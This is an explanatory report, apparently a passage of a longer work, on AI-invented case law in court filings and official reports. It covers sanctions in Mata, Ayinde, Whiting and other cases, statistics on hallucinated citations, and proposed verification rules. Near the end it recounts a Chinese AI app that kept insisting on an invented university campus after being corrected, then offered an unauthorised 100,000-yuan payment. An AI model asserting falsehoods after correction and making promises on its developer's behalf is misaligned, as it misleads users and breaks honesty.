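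Deloitte's corrected version, issued in October 2025, disclosed the use of a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte also agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee. The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. The false quotation was still serious, because the report advised the government on whether its system complied with the law. The department could seek its money back under its contract, but a jobseeker who lost benefits because officials relied on bad advice would have no contract with Deloitte.

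### When a court adopts an invented case

Unlike a false citation in a consultant's report, a court order has legal force even if the judge relied on a case that does not exist. People must generally obey the order until a court changes or vacates (cancels) it. Other lawyers may also cite it, and anyone who checks their citation will find a real decision.

In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia trial court relied on two non-existent cases when it refused to reopen Nimat Shahid's divorce. She had argued that her husband had not properly notified her of the divorce case. American judges often ask the winning side for a proposed order, and the husband's lawyer appears to have drafted this one. When Shahid appealed, the lawyer's brief contained 11 more citations that were fabricated or irrelevant. The Georgia Court of Appeals suspected generative AI, fined the lawyer $2,500, vacated the order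 and sent the case back. Until then, the order had kept the divorce in place, and Shahid had to pay for an appeal to overturn it.

Two federal judges withdrew their own orders in July 2025. Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had refused to dismiss a shareholders' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix, in an opinion that misstated the outcomes of real cases and contained invented quotations. Shareholders suing a different company had cited the opinion before he withdrew it. Judge Henry Wingate had temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public education. His order misquoted that law and named people who were not parties to the case. He replaced it with a corrected version that still blocked the law.

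In letters to Senator Charles Grassley that October, Neals attributed the errors to an intern who had used ChatGPT, and Wingate to a law clerk who had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Each court had issued a draft before the usual checks.

### Accountability for agencies and judges

New York's city council passed a law in 2025 creating an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess the city's automated tools and handle complaints from the public. The city was supposed to open it by June 2026, but City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign of it in July. The comptroller could use an audit to criticise the MyCity bot but not to compensate anyone it had misled.

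American judges are immune from lawsuits for damages over their rulings, even careless ones, so a litigant's main remedy is to ask the judge for a correction or to appeal. Anyone can file a misconduct complaint against a federal judge, but the process excludes complaints about whether a decision was right, and only Congress can remove a judge from office. Neals and Wingate both tightened their checks. Interim guidance for the federal courts, issued the month the two judges withdrew their orders, advises staff to verify anything AI produces.

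An Indian case from 2026 raises the question of whether a court order should stand if it cites invented cases but its result may still be correct. A trial judge in a property dispute had cited four non-existent decisions supplied by an AI tool. In January, the Andhra Pradesh High Court let the order stand, reasoning that the false citations did not matter if the judge had applied the law correctly. That spares the parties another hearing, but the losing side cannot know whether the judge would have decided differently without the invented cases. In February, India's Supreme Court agreed to examine the matter and declared that basing a decision on fake judgments is misconduct, not merely an error.

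## What do courts do to people who file invented cases?

Anyone who signs and files a court document vouches for the law in it, no matter what tool wrote it. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina held that a lawyer is responsible for the authorities he cites "regardless of how they came to appear in the brief".

In civil cases in American federal trial courts, this duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. By filing a document, a lawyer or self-represented litigant certifies that, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", they believe its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. An invented case is not existing law and gives no reason to change it. The duty continues after filing, so someone who keeps relying on a case after learning that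 it doesn't exist breaks the rule even if the original mistake was honest.

The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a rule requiring filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. Many commenters said existing rules already required accuracy, and the court dropped the proposal, as Chief Judge Elrod recounts in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026).

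### Carelessness and bad faith

An opponent who wants a Rule 11 sanction must first give the filer 21 days to withdraw or correct the document. If the filer does neither, the judge can impose a sanction for an unreasonable filing, even an honest one. When a judge raises the problem without a request from the opponent, the filer does not get those 21 days. New York's federal judges must therefore find bad faith before imposing a sanction on their own initiative, as Judge Castel explained in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023).

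A lawyer acts in bad faith by lying, or by knowing that a case is very probably false and choosing not to find out. Sloppy research alone is not bad faith, so a lawyer who carelessly files an invented case and withdraws it as soon as the opponent objects should avoid a Rule 11 sanction, though a professional regulator could still act.

Courts can also use their inherent powers, which do not depend on any written rule, to fine or suspend a lawyer who abuses the court's process, usually after finding bad faith. Under their own Rule 38, federal appeals courts can award the opponent its losses and up to double its costs if an appeal is frivolous, meaning it has no serious legal basis. The rule covers even inadvertently frivolous appeals, as Judge Bush noted in *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026). Rule 46(c) lets these courts discipline a lawyer for "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar".

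### The English powers

English lawyers owe similar duties under their professional codes. Barristers must not knowingly or recklessly mislead a court, and solicitors remain accountable for work others do for them. Dame Victoria Sharp (2025), in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey and Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, set out what a court can do when a lawyer files false material.

| Response | When it applies |
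|---|---|
| Public criticism | Rarely enough by itself |
| Wasted costs order, which makes the lawyer pay | The lawyer's improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct caused a party unnecessary costs, and an order is just |
| Referral to the lawyer's regulator | Likely to be appropriate whenever a lawyer files false citations |
| Proceedings for contempt of court, with up to two years in prison | The person knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true |
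| Referral to the police for perverting the course of justice, with a maximum of life in prison | The person deliberately filed false material to interfere with justice |

The court can also strike out the case. Carelessness is enough for a costs order but not for contempt. In a case that did not involve AI, a barrister went to prison for 12 months after deliberately getting someone else to put a fake authority before a court.

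### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted cases holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. His firm's research database gave him limited access to federal decisions, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine", and asked it for supporting cases until it produced several. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca checked the style but read none of the cases.

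Two weeks later, in March 2023, Avianca told the court that it could not find most of the cases. The lawyers did not withdraw the document. In April, the judge ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions. LoDuca asked for more time, claiming to be on vacation, but it was Schwartz who was away. LoDuca then filed, under oath, excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Schwartz had already searched for one of these cases, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", and failed to find it. He did not admit using ChatGPT until 25 May, after the court had threatened LoDuca with sanctions, and even then he claimed that it had only supplemented his research.

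Castel found that both men had acted in bad faith, partly because LoDuca had made no inquiry and Schwartz had avoided confirming what he had good reason to suspect. He fined them and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge falsely named as the author of a fake opinion. The judge remarked that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had admitted the truth in March or April.

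The fine was modest for lawyers who had misled a court for weeks. Rule 11 limits a sanction to what is needed to deter the filer and others from doing the same. The judge accepted that the lawyers were sorry and unlikely to do it again, and considered the heavy publicity they had already received.

### Rulings in 2024 and 2025

In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers New York referred a lawyer to its Grievance Panel for failing to check whether her argument was valid. Elrod quotes the court's conclusion that relying on fake opinions is "an abuse of the adversary system". The court took the phrase from the trial judge's ruling in *Mata*, and its endorsement gave those words more weight.

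In *Ayinde*, Frederick Ayinde sued the London borough of Haringey for not housing him while it reviewed its decision that he was not a priority. Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, cited five non-existent cases in his claim. She also wrote that a statute required the council to house him, although the statute provides only that the council "may" do so. The council's solicitor asked for copies of the cases in February 2025. A month later, in a reply drafted by Forey, the charity handling the claim, Haringey Law Centre, referred to "cosmetic errors" and refused to explain them.

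Forey told the judge, Mr Justice Ritchie, that she had copied one of the cases from her own research list. He rejected this because a nonexistent case could not have been in a list of cases she had researched. She denied using AI, and he could not determine whether she had. She later suggested that she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. He ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each and had them referred to their regulators.

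Ritchie also found that Forey had included the cases "not caring whether they existed". That comes close to the lack of honest belief that contempt requires, but contempt must be proved to the criminal standard. The New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that a higher panel of judges decided against contempt proceedings for Forey and for a lawyer in *Al-Haroun*, the case they heard alongside hers. Sharp held that the paralegal who was Forey's contact at the law centre was not at fault, because she had repeatedly asked for the cases and followed her supervisor's instructions.

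An Alabama judge went further in July 2025 in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a prisoner's lawsuit against Jefferson Dunn, the former head of the state's prisons. Three of Dunn's lawyers, from the firm Butler Snow, had filed two motions containing five citations that ChatGPT had made up, according to the ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers off case*. Judge Anna Manasco considered reprimands and modest fines inadequate for such conduct, so besides publicly reprimanding the lawyers, she removed them from the case and referred them to the authorities that license them. In a passage quoted in Shipley's *Federal judge issues scathing order against three Alabama attorneys*, she reasoned that removal fitted the misconduct because lawyers should know that if they make false statements in a case, they will lose the opportunity to take part in it.

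Sylvia Noland lost an employment lawsuit in Los Angeles and appealed. In the appeal, *Noland v. Land of the Free*, her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, used ChatGPT to improve his briefs and then ran the text through Claude, Gemini and Grok, as Mixon describes in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*. He thought that he had checked his work, but he had not opened the cases themselves, which was the only check the court's rule required. Of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief, 21 were fabricated.

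In *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), a lawyer named Mostafavi argued that he had not known AI could invent authorities. The California Court of Appeal rejected that excuse because a lawyer has a basic duty to read what he cites, according to a summary by TDCAA (2025), an association of Texas prosecutors. McGuireWoods' *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions in State's First Published Opinion* (2025) reports that the court fined him $10,000, referred him for possible discipline and ordered that Noland receive a copy of the opinion.

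### The federal appeals courts in 2026

In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a Texas law firm and its owner appealed sanctions of about $33,000, which a trial judge had imposed on them for suing without investigating their client's claims. Heather Hersh, a lawyer at the firm, filed a reply brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. When asked to explain, she said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges searched the free databases she named and found none of the quotations. She admitted using AI only when they asked her directly, and even then claimed it had just helped her organise her arguments.

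In February, Elrod ordered Hersh to pay $2,500 and wrote that the court would probably have been more lenient if Hersh had been honest. The firm had already won the appeal six weeks earlier, when the same judges cancelled the $33,000 order for reasons unrelated to the false quotations.

The penalty was far heavier in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, decided in March. Van Irion and Russ Egli represented Glenn Whiting in three appeals from a dispute over a fireworks show in Tennessee. The judges found more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact in the lawyers' briefs. They ordered the lawyers to say who had written the briefs, whether AI had been used and how the citations had been checked. Irion and Egli replied that the order was void because the court's clerk had signed it instead of a judge, and accused the court of harassment.

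Bush ordered each man to pay the court $15,000, and both jointly to pay the other side's legal fees for all three appeals and double its costs. He found bad faith partly because they had tried to use the courts to force a result that the law did not allow. On that reasoning alone, almost any brief that depends on invented cases would show bad faith. Their refusal to explain the citations was better evidence of it. The court never learned whether they had used AI and did not need to know to penalise them.

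Three weeks later, the same court dealt with a lawyer who admitted everything. Steven Howe represented John Farris, who was appealing against a longer sentence for a leading role in drug trafficking. The government was paying Howe because Farris could not afford a lawyer. Howe had a staff member upload documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool sold with the legal database Westlaw, and spent six hours working on its draft. The judges' first clue was the name of the file he submitted, "CoCounsel Skill Results".

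In *United States v. Farris* (2026), every case cited in the briefs of Howe, a lawyer, was real, but three quotations did not appear in their sources. His main brief also claimed that the Sixth Circuit had reversed a similar sentence increase in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld the increase. The court treated these errors as a breach of the same duty that lawyers breach by citing a fictitious case. The judges credited Howe's candour and his 40 years without discipline, but they denied him any pay for the appeal, removed him from it and sent their opinion to the chief judge to consider discipline.

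### What raises or lowers the penalty

Judges consistently treat honesty after the errors are discovered as important, but the penalties do not follow a scale. Hersh misled her judges about 21 errors and paid $2,500, and the order imposed no other penalty. Howe told the truth about far fewer errors and lost his pay and his client. The two lawyers were before different courts, and Howe's was considering how to handle a pending appeal.

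Persisting with false citations after someone questions them is worse than filing them. In an Alabama bankruptcy case in November 2025, Judge Christopher Hawkins publicly reprimanded a lawyer who had "doubled down, tripled down, and quadrupled down" on arguments that her authorities did not support. Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* (2025) reports that her former firm avoided a sanction. Rule 11 normally makes a firm share responsibility for its lawyers' violations, as happened in *Mata*.

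Courts also consider earlier misconduct. Tennessee's highest court had censured Egli in 2017 for a lack of candour, and a federal trial court suspended Irion for five years while he and Egli were briefing the *Whiting* appeals. Bush cited both as reasons for a harsher penalty, and thought smaller fines in other cases had failed to stop the problem.

Ignorance has become a weaker excuse as the risk has become better known. Howe said he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel, but the Sixth Circuit answered that lawyers must know how a tool can go wrong before they use it, even one from a trusted supplier. Ignoring a firm's warnings can also lead to a harsher penalty. Butler Snow had repeatedly cautioned its lawyers about AI, and Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) reports that Manasco saw this as a reason to go beyond a fine and reprimand.

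Courts hold supervisors partly responsible when they leave the checking to others. Haringey Law Centre did not verify the citations of the barristers it hired, and it had to pay half of the costs order even though its lawyers had not imagined that a barrister would cite nonexistent cases. Sharp warned that in future cases the court would ask whether the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers had taken practical steps to prevent misuse of AI.

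American courts often let a lawyer from another state appear in a single case alongside a local lawyer, who may do little of the writing. Two rulings from 2026 treated these local lawyers differently. In one, from Mississippi in June, lawyers on both sides had cited non-existent cases. The two out-of-state lawyers admitted using AI without checking its output, and the two local lawyers admitted signing the briefs without reviewing them. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors* reports that Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four from the case. She fined the out-of-state lawyers $3,500 and $2,500 and barred them from her district for two years, and she fined the local lawyers $1,000 each.

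A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had breached professional conduct rules but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two. The third was local counsel, who received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. He had little time to check the brief, though he could have refused to sign it. LoDuca had a similar role in *Mata*, but he lied about the vacation, which helps explain why he shared the full penalty.

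### People without a lawyer

Rule 11 applies to self-represented litigants as well as lawyers. It requires an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances," so a judge can expect less of someone without legal training or access to a paid database. In *Ferris v. Amazon.com Services* (2025), which Elrod cites, a Mississippi court still ordered a self-represented man to pay what Amazon had spent responding to his fabricated citations.

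When a litigant has no lawyer, a court cannot report him to a licensing body or remove him as counsel, so it is more likely to reject the argument, order him to pay costs or, in a serious case, dismiss his claim. In England, wasted costs orders and professional codes apply to lawyers, but anyone can commit contempt. A litigant who honestly believed a chatbot would lack the state of mind that contempt requires. Such a belief is plausible, since people in the trust experiments seldom checked citations.

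### What happens to the client's case

Courts usually try to punish the lawyer and spare the client. Bush did not penalize Whiting because there was no evidence that Whiting took part in the misconduct, though he lost his appeals on other grounds. Farris will get a new lawyer and new briefs but has to wait longer for a decision on his sentence. Ayinde already had somewhere to live by the time the judge considered the invented cases.

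In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark lawsuit in New York, the defendant's lawyer, Steven Feldman, filed false citations on three occasions, as Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026) recounts. He continued despite court orders and warnings about sanctions. Judge Katherine Polk Failla let him explain himself in person and found that only a few of his answers were true. On 5 February 2026, she struck out his client's submissions and entered a default judgment, so Affable Avenue lost without a ruling on its defence.

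A default judgment is harsh on a company that relied on its lawyer. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that the company could now sue him for malpractice (professional negligence). It would generally have to prove that a competent lawyer would have achieved a better result, so it might recover nothing if its defence was weak.

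### Who pays for the checking

Each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, and a fine goes to the court. An opponent who spends hours searching for invented cases therefore recovers the cost of that work only if the judge makes a separate order.

| Case | Who raised the problem | Paid to the court | Paid to the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* | The opponent | $5,000 | Nothing, as it did not ask |
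| *Ayinde* | The opponent | Nothing | £4,000 |
| *Noland* | The court | $10,000 | Nothing, as the court refused |
| *Fletcher* | The court | $2,500 | Nothing |
| *Whiting* | The court, prompted by a footnote in the opponent's brief | $30,000 | Legal fees for three appeals and double costs |

In *Noland*, the court considered the appeal frivolous but refused to award the other side its legal fees, because that side had not reported the fabrications and seems to have learned of them only from the court (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2025). The refusal gives lawyers a reason to check their opponents' citations, but it also left a party that had done nothing dishonest to pay for defending against a baseless appeal.

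Orders that compensate the opponent vary in what they cover. The order in *Ferris* covered only the cost of dealing with the fabricated citations, while the one in *Whiting* covered the entire appeals because the judges considered them almost entirely frivolous. According to LexBlog, Failla awarded the opponent its fees in *Flycatcher* because Feldman had acted in bad faith and multiplied the proceedings.

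The public also bears some of the cost. In *Farris*, the judges and their staff had to investigate the quotations themselves, and public funds will pay for a second lawyer to write the briefs again. Withholding Howe's pay offsets part of that cost.

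## Have sanctions reduced invented citations?

Nobody has shown that sanctions have reduced invented citations. Court decisions about invented citations multiplied in 2025 even as penalties grew heavier. The number per quarter began to fall in 2026, but AI tools were also improving. Measuring the effect of sanctions would require knowing what share of AI-assisted filings contain an invention, but the available figures count only the inventions that courts noticed.

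### What the database counts

Most published counts come from Charlotin's database. Charlotin started it in April 2025 because he could find little data on whether hallucinations were a real problem for courts (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction.

Charlotin includes a decision if the court did more than mention AI in passing and concluded, expressly or by implication, that one side had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation is not enough, although he makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged AI use. Many of the cases ended in a warning or no penalty, so the total is not a count of sanctions.

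Charlotin's total is best read as a minimum, even if a few of the inventions it counts turn out to have come from people rather than chatbots. A lawyer who withdraws a brief as soon as the opponent objects may never appear in a decision, and a fake case that nobody looks up goes unrecorded. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a Kansas case from January 2026, the judge warned a self-represented plaintiff without establishing whether his brief contained inventions. Charlotin ran his own checking software on the brief and found at least two.

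| Date | Decisions listed worldwide |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | about 120 |
| June 2025 | 149 |
| December 2025 | 712 |
| Late January 2026 | 912 |
| Early April 2026 | over 1,200 |
| Late May 2026 | 1,522 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* gives the December figure and reports that courts wrote about 90% of those decisions in 2025. The April figure is from Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), and the October figure is from Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company that downloaded the database. Robert reports the latest figure.

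### Is the number falling?

Charlotin's list has 462 decisions from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second and 376 from the third. By late November it had 117 from the fourth. Charlotin told Robert that the decline is largely due to better AI models and tools.

Part of the decline is probably due to delays in recording decisions. Based on the quarterly figures, and assuming second-quarter decisions were spread evenly, courts had issued about 1,700 of these decisions by the end of May. Charlotin's list had 1,522 at the time, so he added about 170 later. Without correcting for the delay, the average fell by a third, from 5.1 decisions a day in the first quarter to 3.4 since July. If 170 decisions were also missing from the list in November, the recent average would be about 4.5 a day, a fall of only about an eighth.

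He has also been adding entries more slowly, with the rate falling from about five a day between late May and 10 October to about three and a half a day since. This rate doesn't depend on when the cases were decided, but it does depend on how much time he spends searching. A modest decline in 2026 therefore seems likely, but there isn't proof of a steep one.

### Who gets caught

About 68% of the entries in October 2026 were American, partly because Charlotin finds US court records easier to obtain than those of other countries. A separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases that month (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

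Vaquill AI counted 885 American entries for self-represented litigants and 587 involving lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Only 158 of the 587 record a payment. The median is $3,000, and some of the payments are for the opponent's legal fees rather than fines.

For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, the Stanford policy fellow Riana Pfefferkorn downloaded the American entries on 9 October 2025, kept the 114 that involved lawyers or paralegals, and read the court orders to identify who had filed the false material. She then looked up the size of each firm, sometimes guessing from its name that a lawyer worked alone.

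Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, 65 were lawyers practising alone and 51 were firms with two to 25 lawyers, together 90% of the total. The filer represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, and one of them appeared in four cases within 30 days.

Pfefferkorn suggests that small firms are short of time and support staff, which makes AI tools attractive. That is plausible, but she doesn't compare her figures with the share of all court filings that come from small firms. If small firms file most of the documents in American courts, they would account for most of the invented citations without being any more careless than large firms.

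Her figures on tools are even more limited, because only 34 of the 114 cases name one. Of these, 18 involved ChatGPT and six involved Westlaw's AI products. Vaquill AI's later count is similar, with 117 of the 587 entries naming a tool. About half of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. Lawyers who buy a specialist tool clearly still need to check its citations, but we can't tell from either count which tool is safest without knowing how many lawyers use each.

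### More AI use and more lawsuits

The number of documents with invented citations can rise even when the rate falls. Suppose people file 1,000 AI-assisted documents in one year and 5% contain an invented citation, then file 10,000 the next year and 1% do. The number of affected documents doubles from 50 to 100, although the rate falls by four-fifths.

AI use in American courts seems to have grown very fast. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) report that detection software flagged AI-written text in 1% of sampled federal complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) from 2023 and 18% from early 2026. The sample had 1,600 complaints from eight years. If it was spread evenly, these percentages represent two complaints and 36, which is enough to show an increase but not to measure its size precisely.

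People without lawyers are also suing more often. They filed 27,370 federal suits in 2023 and 41,490 in 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). Shah and Levy's percentages imply that about 270 of the 2023 complaints and 7,500 of the 2025 complaints were AI-assisted, though the 2025 estimate uses their early-2026 rate. Each case also generates more paperwork. By mid-2025, self-represented cases had 158% more docket entries (records of filings, orders and hearings) in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT.

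Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, got a lower figure with a different method. He scored 12,842 complaints from self-represented litigants on three stylistic features associated with AI, and set the threshold using complaints written before ChatGPT. After subtracting the share that would have crossed the threshold without AI, he estimated that 13.9% of later complaints not written on a court's standard form showed signs of AI drafting. That is an average for late 2022 to 2025, so it doesn't contradict a figure of 18% for 2026.

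The flagged complaints contained more citations, so each complaint had more chances to include an invented case. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints, compared with 53.6% of the others. Cohen-Sasson did not test whether false citations caused the difference, and people with weaker claims may be more likely to use AI.

Both estimates depend on recognising AI-written text. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* calls detection software a suspect research method. Shah and Levy partly address this concern, since their detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints from before the AI period. But Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same Californian complaints, depending on its settings. After calibrating their method on filings from Charlotin's database, the Stanford researchers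 found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County.

The growing number of users explains less of the recent rise among lawyers. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Over the same period, the annual pace of American entries involving lawyers more than doubled. But lawyers may be using AI for more of each document, and summer associates work at firms that can afford them, so their AI use is a poor guide to that of lawyers who practise alone.

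### Better detection and more publication

Since *Mata*, judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for invented cases, and free archives make the search easier. A judge who once ignored a citation she couldn't find may now write a paragraph about it. Publicity for the database also brings in more referrals. All of this would raise the count even if what people file hadn't changed.

Errors can also become harder to detect. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, notes that 933 of the 2,203 matters then in the database involved a real authority cited for something it does not support. A quick search for the case name would not catch such an error. If better models invent fewer cases but still misstate real ones, part of the recent decline may be due to courts missing errors.

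### What would show whether sanctions work

Researchers could take a random sample of filings from the same courts each year, check every citation, and calculate the share of filings with an invented one. They would not need to know which filings AI had helped write, because a sample from before ChatGPT would show how often human error produces similar results. To estimate a rate per AI-assisted filing, they would also have to identify those filings reliably. The studies of AI-written complaints measure AI use but not false citations, and Liu and colleagues measured what ChatGPT produces rather than what people file after checking it. Vaquill AI warns that the database gives no rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged.

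Comparing lawyers with self-represented litigants gives a rough test of whether sanctions deter. Both groups can use the improved models, but lawyers risk larger payments and the loss of their licences. Of the 30 most recent entries for self-represented litigants in a late-May 2026 copy of Charlotin's database, only three record a payment, and the largest was $1,000. If the heavier penalties deterred lawyers, their share of new entries should have shrunk.

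Lawyers' share of the two groups' American entries barely fell, from 42% in Pfefferkorn's October 2025 download to just under 40% of those added over the following year, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison is crude, because the two groups may have taken up AI at different speeds. Lawyers could also have become more careful while judges became more willing to write about lawyers' mistakes.

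### Why judges think lighter penalties have failed

Several judges have concluded that mild penalties do not deter invented citations. Liu and colleagues cite *HoosierVac*, a February 2025 Indiana case, as an example of courts increasing sanctions after finding lighter responses insufficient. Judges Bush and Manasco gave similar reasons for the heavier penalties they imposed in *Whiting* and *Johnson*. In March 2026, a federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, which Michigan Public describes as a possible record.

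These judges notice only the people whom earlier penalties failed to deter. A lawyer who read about *Mata* and then checked her citations never comes to their attention. Although their experience is good evidence that fines have not ended the problem, it does little to show that fines have had no effect.

Some lawyers cite invented cases again after a court has warned them. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised his state's supreme court that it would not happen again, and then did it again. A larger fine or a suspension may be necessary for someone like him. But these penalties would do little to deter litigants who don't know that chatbots invent cases, and Liu and colleagues note that courts have found self-represented people are often unaware of this.

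How much harsher the penalties should become also depends on how common invented citations are. Charlotin thinks there are not many cases, all things considered. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) calls the 719 cases known at the time a tiny part of American litigation, but warns that the danger of invented law comes from the cases nobody detects. Federal courts alone receive about 150,000 civil cases a year, excluding prisoners' petitions, so even several thousand undetected inventions would affect a small share of lawsuits, though they would matter a great deal to the people involved.

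### New rules on checking citations

Some American states have responded by changing the rules for filings instead of relying on penalties alone.

| Place | Rule | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Filings must verify that authorities exist and are accurately cited | Adopted |
| California (courts) | Courts must adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinated output | Adopted |
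| California (lawyers) | Lawyers must verify that authorities exist and are accurate | Proposed by the State Bar |
| Texas | Anyone who signs a filing states that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Proposed |
| Illinois | Filers may use AI if they meet existing legal and ethical standards | In force |

In June, the UNC Law Library said the Florida change was about to appear in the published law reports. In the autumn, Demir listed the California State Bar's and Texas's plans as proposals. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi had already dropped its certification rule. The English court in *Ayinde* relied on lawyers' existing duties.

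Some judges require certification only from people who have already filed false citations. Vaquill AI reports that in June 2026, the federal appeals court for the western states suspended two lawyers for six months and required their firm to certify its filings for two years. A Missouri judge ordered a self-represented litigant to attach a certificate to every future filing. Such orders spare everyone else the paperwork, but they cannot prevent a filer's first invented citation.

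Opponents of special rules can argue that a second prohibition adds nothing, because an invented case already breaches Rule 11. A lawyer who signs a brief without reading the cases will probably sign a certificate without reading them too. Rules that require filers to disclose whether they used AI have a further weakness, because AI is now built into ordinary writing software and research databases. Pfefferkorn's list of tools includes Grammarly, which many people use to correct their spelling. A co-chair of the Illinois task force said that courts cannot "be a dam across a river that’s already flowing at flood capacity", according to Route Fifty's *As AI-generated fake content mars legal cases, states want guardrails* (2026).

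The best argument for a special rule is that people would learn of the risk before they file. Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry, and a self-represented litigant might think she has made one by asking a second chatbot. She would know that wasn't enough if she had to sign a statement that she had found every case she cites in a court record or legal database. The statement would also make dishonesty easier to prove, since a lawyer who signed it without checking could hardly claim to have misunderstood the requirement.

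That argument supports rules like Florida's, which apply to every citation however it was produced, more than it supports rules that require people to disclose AI use. Pfefferkorn would go further and have every court require lawyers to declare that they understand AI makes mistakes, with compulsory training on AI research tools. She accepts that some lawyers would sign the declaration and still file invented cases.

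*How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (Lawyer Ex Machina, 2026) describes two other proposals. Shay Elbaum would require filers to attach copies of any unpublished cases they cite, so they would have to find the text. A chatbot can invent the text too, as ChatGPT did in *Mata*, but a filer who looked for a copy in a legal database would discover the problem. Oliver Roberts would require courts to report AI-related sanctions to the federal courts' administrative office. Researchers would then have a fuller count of penalties than one scholar can assemble, but the count would not include inventions that nobody noticed.

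## Is the model's developer liable for what it invents?

Developers have defeated claims for damages in China and in the US state of Georgia. German courts have ordered Google and xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, to stop repeating false statements about organisations.

Most of these cases concern false facts about people or companies rather than invented rules, but a developer could use the same defences against someone who relied on an invented statute. In all of them, the developer also ran the service the public used, so they don't settle whether a company that only supplies a model to an airline or a city is liable for what the airline's or city's chatbot produces.

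### A promise to pay 100,000 yuan

In June 2025, a man in China asked a general-purpose AI app about university admissions. The app invented a campus of a real university and insisted that the campus existed when he objected, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*. When he presented evidence that it was wrong, the app replied that it would pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if its information was incorrect, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

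The invented campus is an ordinary false fact, but the promise is closer to an invented authority because it described a compensation policy that the developer had never adopted.

The court dismissed the whole claim. Two lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons explain its reasons in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). The promise could be binding only if it was a declaration of intent, a statement by which someone takes on a legal obligation. Under Chinese law, only people and organisations can make one, so the app could not bind itself. The app did not bind the developer either, because it was not the developer's agent, representative or messenger, and nothing showed that the developer had programmed it to offer compensation. The court also found that the user could not reasonably rely on the promise, because AI output is so uncertain.

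The point about reliance is convincing on these facts. The user had already disproved the app's claim about the campus when the app made the promise, so he had good reason to distrust it. The point about programming would go too far as a general rule. Companies almost never program a specific false promise into a language model, so requiring proof that they did would excuse nearly every invented policy. However, the court tied this finding to the circumstances of the case.

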